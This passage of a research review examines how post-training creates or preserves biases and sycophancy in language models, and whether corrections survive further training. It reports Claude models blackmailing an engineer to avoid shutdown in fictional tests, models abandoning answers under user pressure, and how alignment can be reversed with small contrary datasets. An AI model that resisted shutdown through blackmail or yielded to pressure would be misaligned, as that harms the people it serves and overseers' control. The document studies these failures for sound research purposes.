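The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push toward it is at least as large as the original gap in log probability. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 30%, a gap of 0.69. After post-training, the probabilities are 95% and 2%, a gap of 3.86. A push of 1.5 would change the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

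Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. Post-training made the models much firmer, increasing the typical lead of their first choice by a factor of two to 20, but it hardly changed which sources influenced them most. For example, a professor's claim generally had more influence than a claim by a stranger who is usually wrong, at both stages. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each pair of base and released models on four datasets, and the direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases.

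In conversation, by contrast, the base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly.

This distinction explains some of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from, but not the low flip rates that Gupta and colleagues found in base models. A model with less certain answers should flip more often when the prompt contains a suggestion, and the base models that Yao and colleagues tested generally did. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite in several of the same models. This may be partly because they gave base models the same prompts as assistants. But Yao and colleagues report that putting base models in a chat format neither created nor removed the behaviour, so the cause remains unclear.

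### Stances on contested questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured something closer to a default framing. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Averaging these probabilities gives the model's stance on the topic, and the drift is the change between two checkpoints:

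drift = average probability of a stance after training − average probability before

The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on each of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains artificial instructions with answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of one Llama model by 0.38, with the change essentially complete after 9% of the training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts matched the slant of each dataset. On the topics tested, 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive, although both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions.

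Preference optimisation on two standard datasets usually changed the stances less. In most pairs, the better and worse answers differed in style, tone or length but took similar positions. Some shifts were still substantial. SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised the share of supportive responses on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the data or the methods limited the drift by creating 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the SFT model, left it unchanged. Preference optimisation can therefore change a stance considerably, depending on the method and on whether the paired answers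 disagree.

Post-training can move different models in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on cases where a person's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Post-training moved Llama towards allowing the preference, and DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norm.

#### Conflicting evidence on preference data

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that SFT also matters more than preference optimisation for sycophancy. They tested three open models on three benchmarks. After SFT, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

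The scores of OLMo 3 7B, one of their models, rose by 2 to 4 points at the DPO stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at that stage. Both results may be right, since the tests differ, but together they rule out a general claim that preference data barely matter.

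The second paper also describes 15 DPO experiments in which one model wrote the preferred answers and another wrote the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became. As the title indicates, this can happen with neutral data. By analogy, an assistant might learn to favour analysis even if the answers it was trained on never mention analysis, and a researcher who searched the preference data for rankings that favour analysis would find none.

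### The amount and the pattern

Two models can have the same average and still differ on individual questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked both averages and answers to individual questions across 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. The models read short moral stories, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. The effect of disagreement is measured by how much more often the model dropped its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

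In most lineages, the effect was present before post-training. Between the base model and the finished model, it changed by a median of 0.11, up in some lineages and down in others. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 during 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced data that included instructions. A base model may therefore already have had some of the training that researchers associate with assistants, depending on what its developer put into midtraining. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning.

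The questions on which a model gave way changed much more. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of answers predicts the finished model's pattern:

I = 1 − (prediction error with the pattern) / (prediction error without it)

Both predictions also use the checkpoint's answers when the user applies no pressure. A value of 1 means adding the pattern removes all the remaining error, and 0 means it doesn't help. The median for base models was 0.03. For Tülu 3 8B, its own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85, while another assistant built on the same base scored 0.19.

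Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both come from Llama 3.1 8B, but they responded very differently to disagreement in the peanut story. The probability of dropping the verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant. Two assistants with the same base might similarly favour analysis equally often overall, but one mainly on health questions and the other mainly on career questions.

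This may not contradict Itzhak and colleagues, whose models resembled others with the same base even on individual scenarios. Huang and Cai's measure excludes whatever can be predicted from the answers a model gives without pressure, and those answers may contain much of what the models share.

### Do the results conflict?

Gupta and colleagues asked whether post-training makes a behaviour appear, while Itzhak and colleagues asked why fine-tuned models differ from one another, so their answers can both be right. Suppose two base models each favour analysis in 50% of their answers, and training on the same instruction dataset moves one to 80% and the other to 30%. Post-training produced both preferences, but the shifts must have gone in opposite directions because of the base models, since nothing else differed.

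Some direct evidence indicates that a latent tendency can survive post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) copied activations between base and post-trained models to find which activations produced stereotyped answers. Activations from the base model had nearly the same effect in the post-trained model as that model's own. Post-training changed the strength of individual stereotypes but mostly kept their ranking. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' persona vectors also worked after post-training, which supports the same conclusion.

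Still, the idea of a latent bias explains little if researchers infer it only after the bias has appeared, because any bias in a finished model could then be called latent in its base model. For a stronger test, researchers could measure some property of several base models, use it to predict which way each will lean after fine-tuning, and then check the predictions.

A bigger obstacle to applying these results is that they mostly measure how models respond to cues, not how they frame ideas by default. Gupta, Yao, and Huang and Cai all studied responses to hints or disagreement. Itzhak and colleagues' scores are mostly differences between a neutral prompt and a misleading one, so they also measure the effect of the prompt's framing. A model that called analysis more advanced in response to both prompts would score zero.

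Bhatia and colleagues came closest to measuring defaults, and in their experiments the instruction data had a strong influence. But that data contained many answers on the topics they tested. Flan and Tulu-2 may contain few examples relevant to the framing effect, which would make differences between base models more likely to persist. Whether post-training replaces a ranking of analysis over intuition may also depend on how often its examples compare the two, which none of these studies measured.

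### When base models answer badly

Base models' unreliable answers also weaken these comparisons. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test where guessing would give 25%. A model that guesses will have a bias score near zero, whatever it learned in pretraining. Gupta and colleagues got about an eighth as many usable questions from the base version of Mistral as from the post-trained version. Yao and colleagues left the OLMo 2 base model out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

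Guessing can hide a preference. Suppose a base model picks at random between analysis and intuition in 60% of its answers and favours analysis in 80% of the rest. The researcher observes

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%

After SFT, the model guesses only 5% of the time but has the same underlying preference:

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 80% = 78.5%

Post-training seems to have added 16.5 points, when all it did was teach the model to answer the question.

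Easy questions with known answers can reveal how often a model guesses. Huang and Cai use such questions to flag checkpoints that don't understand the task. If the base model gets 70% of easy two-option questions right, and misses them only when it guesses, it must be guessing 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%. The researcher can then recover the underlying preference:

(62% − 0.6 × 50%) / 0.4 = 80%

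This correction assumes the model guesses equally often on both kinds of question. If it guesses more often on questions about analysis and intuition, the corrected figure will still be too low.

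## Testing whether a correction lasts

A developer may try to correct a model that ranks analysis above intuition by default. Afterwards, the model will probably do well on test questions like those in the correction data, but it may still steer people towards analysis when it gives advice, or return to the old ranking after its next round of training.

### Where a correction can act

The easiest correction is an instruction in the prompt, such as "don't call either kind of reasoning better unless the task favours it". It works on closed models and is easy to withdraw, but it has no effect once it is left out. It may also fail when the slant is strong, which is when it is most needed. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, the more consistently a model praised something by default, the less often it followed an instruction to criticise it.

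With SFT, the developer can write the desired answers directly. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) had seven experts spend about a year writing or revising 2,800 example answers based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Assessors compared models on 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred the model trained on the examples in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding 5,400 preference pairs made a smaller difference (28.0% against 20.9%), which could be due to chance. This fits *Value Drifts*, where SFT usually moved stances more than preference optimisation did.

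One advantage of preference optimisation is that the rejected answer can show the model exactly what to avoid. Sencar and colleagues used answers that their experts had marked unacceptable as the rejected ones. Correcting a tendency to rank analysis above intuition would require pairs whose answers differ in that ranking, not just in style.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it can correct behaviour in long tasks that nobody has written examples for. However, it can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes gives. New midtraining text acts earliest and could affect many kinds of answers at once. The main reason to think this might work is the gap that survived post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment. But the developer needs the base model and has to repeat all the later training.

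### Planting a preference to see if it can be removed

To compare methods of correction, researchers need models whose preferences they already know. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) created such models by planting opinions during post-training. Their results therefore concern preferences learned late in training, not those learned from pretraining text.

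The researchers chose American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. They did this for Democrats and Republicans, for two levels of education, and for two religious groups. They set some of the questions aside and had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of the others. From these they built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving one group's answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

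The researchers then trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths. Each path began with SFT. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning), or both in either order. Only the last stage used an unbalanced set, except in tests of removal.

The agreement score measures which group a model sides with:

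Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means that it sides with both equally often. If p is the first group's share of the training examples, the amplification score is

Amp = Agr − p when p is above 0.5

Amp = p − Agr when p is below 0.5

In a hypothetical case, 70% of the examples favour analysis, and the model sides with analysis on 90 of 100 questions. Its agreement is 0.90, so amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The maximum possible amplification in this case is 0.30.

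The next table shows the paper's amplification scores, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | 17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 13 | −9 |

On questions that the training covered, the models were more lopsided than their data in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. On other questions, their answers still moved towards the majority in the data, but by less than the imbalance in the data. Adding five times as many general knowledge questions to the SFT data reduced this amplification only slightly. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportions in the data.

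Some of the amplification comes from how the researchers recorded answers. They took the most probable option, which, like greedy decoding, turns a 70% lean into 100%. They therefore also compared the models' full probabilities with the full spread of answers in each group. By this measure, amplification was smaller, especially after SFT, but didn't disappear.

That check doesn't settle the matter, because the groups themselves are divided. Suppose that 60% of Democrats answer "yes" to a question and 60% of Republicans answer "no". A model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, exactly matching its training data. It is 0.1 away from the Democrats and 0.3 away from the Republicans, who are 0.2 apart, so its score is

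0.5 + (0.3 − 0.1) / (2 × 0.2) = 1.0

The score indicates amplification, although the model has only matched its data.

### Why balanced data worked for SFT but not for DPO

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove preferences. They trained 11 copies of Llama with SFT, one on each mixture of Democratic and Republican answers, and trained each copy again on every mixture. The table shows the results for the copy first trained only on Republican answers. "Balanced" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

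| Second stage | Still Republican | Balanced | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0–40% Democratic answers | 50% | 60–100% |
| DPO | 0–60% | 70% | 80–100% |
| GRPO | 0–100% | never | never |

SFT restored balance because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the new examples, whatever the model preferred before. With balanced examples, the loss is lowest at 50%. All 11 copies of each of the three models became balanced when the share of Democratic answers was between 40% and 60%.

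DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the stage. The paper doesn't derive the consequence, but it follows from the loss. Take the odds of the Democratic answer, meaning its probability divided by that of the Republican answer, and let

z = β × (log odds now − log odds at the start)

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. If the Democratic answer is the preferred one in a share p of the pairs, the average loss is

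−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This loss is lowest when σ(z) = p. In balanced data p is 0.5, so z is zero and the odds don't change. A model that gave the Republican answer 90% of the time before training would still do so afterward, because the effects of opposing pairs cancel out.

For other mixtures, the lowest loss is at

odds now = odds at the start × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

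With β at 0.1, a common choice, raising the Democratic share to 60% multiplies the odds of the Democratic answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The model that favoured the Republican answer 90% of the time would then favour the Democratic one 86% of the time. The two answers would be equally likely at a Democratic share of about 55%. Real training often stops before it reaches the lowest loss, but the formula explains why DPO can seem to do nothing at one mixture and overcorrect at another. It also explains why DPO amplifies a small imbalance when it starts from a neutral model.

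GRPO failed for another reason. The model answers each question eight times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches a target drawn from the training mixture. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the target is Democratic and all eight answers sampled in GRPO are Republican, every reward is zero and no answer has an advantage. A model that gives the Republican answer 99% of the time will give it all eight times on 92% of questions (0.99⁸), so it has very little to learn from. GRPO did bring the copy trained only on Democratic answers back to balance, but the new data had to be at least 80% Republican.

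Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences even harder to remove. When DPO came first and GRPO second, four to eight of the 11 copies, depending on the model, didn't become balanced under any mixture. This order also amplified the data's slant the least, so a developer who chose it to avoid exaggerating the data might find an existing slant unusually hard to correct.

#### What the models may have learned instead

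These results have a serious weakness, because the models seem to have learned partly to choose high or low numbers rather than answers that match one group's opinions. Many of the questions use a scale, so one group's answers may tend to have higher numbers than the other's. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the relationship between training mixture and agreement usually reversed too. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, much more after DPO or GRPO than after SFT alone.

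The account of how each method treats an existing preference doesn't depend on what the preference is about, so it may well hold for written rankings too, although the effect sizes probably won't transfer. Someone who uses multiple-choice data to correct a ranking of analysis over intuition should mix the order of the options in training and reverse it in testing.

### Corrected models with a different past

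A balanced score also doesn't measure how well the balance holds under pressure. Liu and colleagues tested 297 versions of Llama with different training histories by pushing each towards the side it favoured less. They measured the flip rate, the share of a model's favoured answers that switched to the other side.

One test was a brief further fine-tuning on 40 examples of the other side's answers. After three stages of training, this flipped 83% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 62% in models that had gone the other way, but only 25% to 28% in models that had kept their first preference. The difference was smaller after two stages, with 35% to 37% of answers flipped in models that had switched and 20% to 26% in models that had not. Reversed preferences were therefore less stable than preferences that had stayed the same throughout training.

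A prompt telling the model to ignore everything else and output the other side's option number flipped 58% of answers in two-stage models that had been neutral from the start. It flipped 5% to 7% in models that a second stage had brought back to neutral. A developer who saw only the agreement scores would have expected both groups to behave alike. But these were base models trained only on survey questions, so a normal assistant would probably follow such an instruction more often.

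#### Transfer to student models

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences answer questions from ordinary tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, 5,000 from each. They then trained three small models on the answers and gave them the opinion questions.

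On average, the students' preferences differed in the same direction as their teachers' for every test, student, training path and pair of groups. The effect was small. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on the questions covered in training, and the students' by 1.5 to 5.6. Habits of choosing particular option numbers can't easily explain the whole effect, because the teachers answered the mathematics questions in free text.

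Correcting a model does not correct student models already trained on its outputs. A corrected model could also regain a little of its slant if its developer later trains it on answers from an uncorrected one, even if those answers are only about arithmetic.

### Do models return to their pretraining?

Preferences learned in pretraining may be harder to remove because they come from much more text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when someone trains them further.

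Researchers have used compression to test whether a correction lasts. A program can use a language model to compress text by giving likely tokens short codes, with a token of probability p taking about −log₂ p bits. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length. The better a model predicts a kind of text, the lower its rate for that text, so the rate can show how far the model has moved from each of its training sets.

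Ji and colleagues derive that when a small new dataset disturbs the model, the size of each older dataset determines how well the model keeps it:

|D₁| × change for D₁ ≈ |D₂| × change for D₂

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model moves 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining text, measured by the change in divergence between the model and each dataset. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

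The proof treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together and compressed them as well as possible. In practice, a developer usually trains on the other data first, then fine-tunes on the new data alone. The proof also assumes a particular distribution for the data, which the authors call their main theoretical limitation.

#### The experiments

In one experiment, researchers saved three copies of a model at different points during supervised fine-tuning. They trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later copy trained on an earlier copy's answers. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The researchers interpret this as resistance to alignment, but the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to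 predict.

The other experiment tested for a rebound. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started higher, fell faster and ended lower. The fall then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretraining behaviour again. Larger models and models with more pretraining also fell faster at first.

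This shows that a small amount of contrary training can undo a larger amount of alignment training. It is weaker evidence that models return to their pretrained behaviour, because the new data pushed them in the direction they moved. Stronger evidence would be the old behaviour coming back after training on something unrelated, such as arithmetic. The authors cite other work in which harmless fine-tuning data weakened a model's safety training, but their experiments didn't test this. They also say they haven't tested elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

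Later work suggests that the outcome depends on more than the amount of data. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), some training examples cause much more reversion than others, especially those whose targets differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. A few hundred such examples could therefore do more damage than many thousands of ordinary ones. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reversed preferences were also easy to undo, even though the later stages used at least as many examples as the first. So an earlier preference may be easy to restore even if the model didn't learn it from a huge corpus, but the later stages may also have changed the model less per example.

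If elasticity applies to rankings of ideas, a few thousand examples that present analysis and intuition as equals would only weakly correct a ranking repeated throughout the web. The ranking could return during later training, even if that training never mentions analysis or intuition.

### Corrections that reach only some situations

A correction can also fail without any further training if it changes only some of a model's answers. The standard example is Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 study of dialect prejudice. They showed models texts with the same meaning in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what kind of person would write each one. They also asked the models directly about African Americans. Training on human feedback made the direct answers more favourable, but the models still judged writers of the dialect negatively. The newest model in the study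 was GPT-4, so the result is now mainly a warning that testing with direct questions alone can make a correction seem to have worked when it hasn't.

#### Training on advice instead of test cases

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad corrections for a different problem. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes pursued a goal through harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests.

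The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, but its rate of bad behavior fell only to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These are much less like the tests, since the model takes no action itself. Three million tokens of advice improved test scores as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on the test-like dilemmas had not brought a similar gain on the held-out measures.

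The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In one step of the pipeline that produced it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, so changing the type of conversation was not enough. By analogy, a developer might correct a model's preference for analysis better with advice that explains why one approach suits a particular decision than with many statements that the two approaches are equal.

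Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents and stories. This result doesn't show that the improvement would survive training on other kinds of tasks.

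#### Evidence that the effect can fade

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' positive or negative documents about AI. They then put both copies, and a third not trained on the documents, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. None of this later training was about safety.

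On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In conversations, the effects of the positive and negative documents did not differ consistently. Both copies given documents did at least as well as the copy given none, perhaps because any text about alignment made the subject more prominent. In tasks where the model acted on its own, all three copies had about the same average score.

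The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different training text. OpenAI used stories about choices in particular scenarios, while Kutasov and colleagues used explanations of a whole character, followed by related training. Text that explains reasons may carry over better, or it may need later training that supports it. Writing from within Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic overall, saying in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successful cases show that broad correction is possible, but developers can't count on it.

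### Overcorrection and false balance

A correction can also go too far. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model trained only on Republican answers leaned Democratic after a second round of SFT with 60% Democratic answers. The adjustment for benevolence bias also overshot at full strength. If a developer keeps adding examples in favour of intuition until the model's answers no longer contain praise for analysis, users may get advice to trust their instincts about a pension.

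Aiming for an even split is a mistake whenever one option is better. In the earlier invented test, 100 cases favoured analysis and 100 favoured intuition:

| Model | Right when analysis is better | Right when intuition is better | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| After a crude correction | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| After a good correction | 94 | 85 | 179 |

The crude correction removes the difference between the two kinds of error, so the model would score perfectly on a test for slant. But its advice is no better than before, because it makes fewer mistakes about intuition and more about analysis.

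False balance is the same failure in an explanation. A model that answers every question with "both approaches have their strengths" no longer ranks the approaches, but it also doesn't tell the reader what the evidence supports. In their guidelines for disputed religious questions, Sencar and colleagues recommend that answers acknowledge legitimate disagreement while distinguishing a consensus from a majority view and a majority view from a minority one. By the same standard, a model answering a question about reasoning should say which problems suit analysis and which suit practised intuition, without calling either the higher form of thought.

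### A test protocol

A developer should keep three versions of the model: the uncorrected one, the corrected one, and a control trained on neutral text about the same subject. If the budget allows, the developer should train each version several times.

The test should use topics and wordings that don't appear in the correction data. If the data covers careers and education, for example, the test should include medicine, sport and hiring.

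The tests should include indirect tasks, in which the model chooses between two equally successful colleagues, marks essays that defend different ways of deciding, and advises people who never mention analysis or intuition. Some tests should give the assistant another name. In tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude, and its answers about values depended on whether the question was about "Claude" or "you".

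To test whether a correction lasts through a long conversation, the developer should ask the same question at the start and again after 10 and 30 turns, since a small remaining slant may grow as the model builds on its own words. The earlier turns should be neutral in one set of conversations, and in another the user should pressure the model, so that the developer can distinguish a return to the old slant from sycophancy.

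To test whether the correction survives unrelated further training, the developer should train the uncorrected and corrected versions on the same mathematics or coding tasks, then repeat every test. Researchers often skip this step. In an August 2026 report on AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures, Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Separately, training the corrected version on a few dozen contrary examples would show how easily someone could undo the correction on purpose.

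The share of the correction that survives is

retained = (U₂ − C₂) / (U₁ − C₁)

U and C are the rates at which the uncorrected and corrected models favour analysis, before (1) and after (2) the further training. Training both models prevents a general change in their answers from looking like a return to the old default. In these invented results, the two options are always equally good, so the target is 50%:

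| Test | U₁ | C₁ | U₂ | C₂ | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, trained topics | 80% | 52% | 79% | 55% | 86% |
| Direct questions, unseen topics | 80% | 60% | 79% | 68% | 55% |
| After 30 turns | 82% | 63% | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Choice between colleagues | 76% | 71% | 75% | 73% | 40% |

The correction worked on the questions it was meant for, and its effect mostly lasted. It was weaker on unseen topics from the start and later lost almost half its effect there. It lowered the rate in the choice between colleagues by only five points. With 200 pairs per model, a difference of that size could be due to chance, so the 40% in the last column is a ratio of two numbers that may both be noise. The developer would need more pairs to find out whether the correction affected the model's choices.
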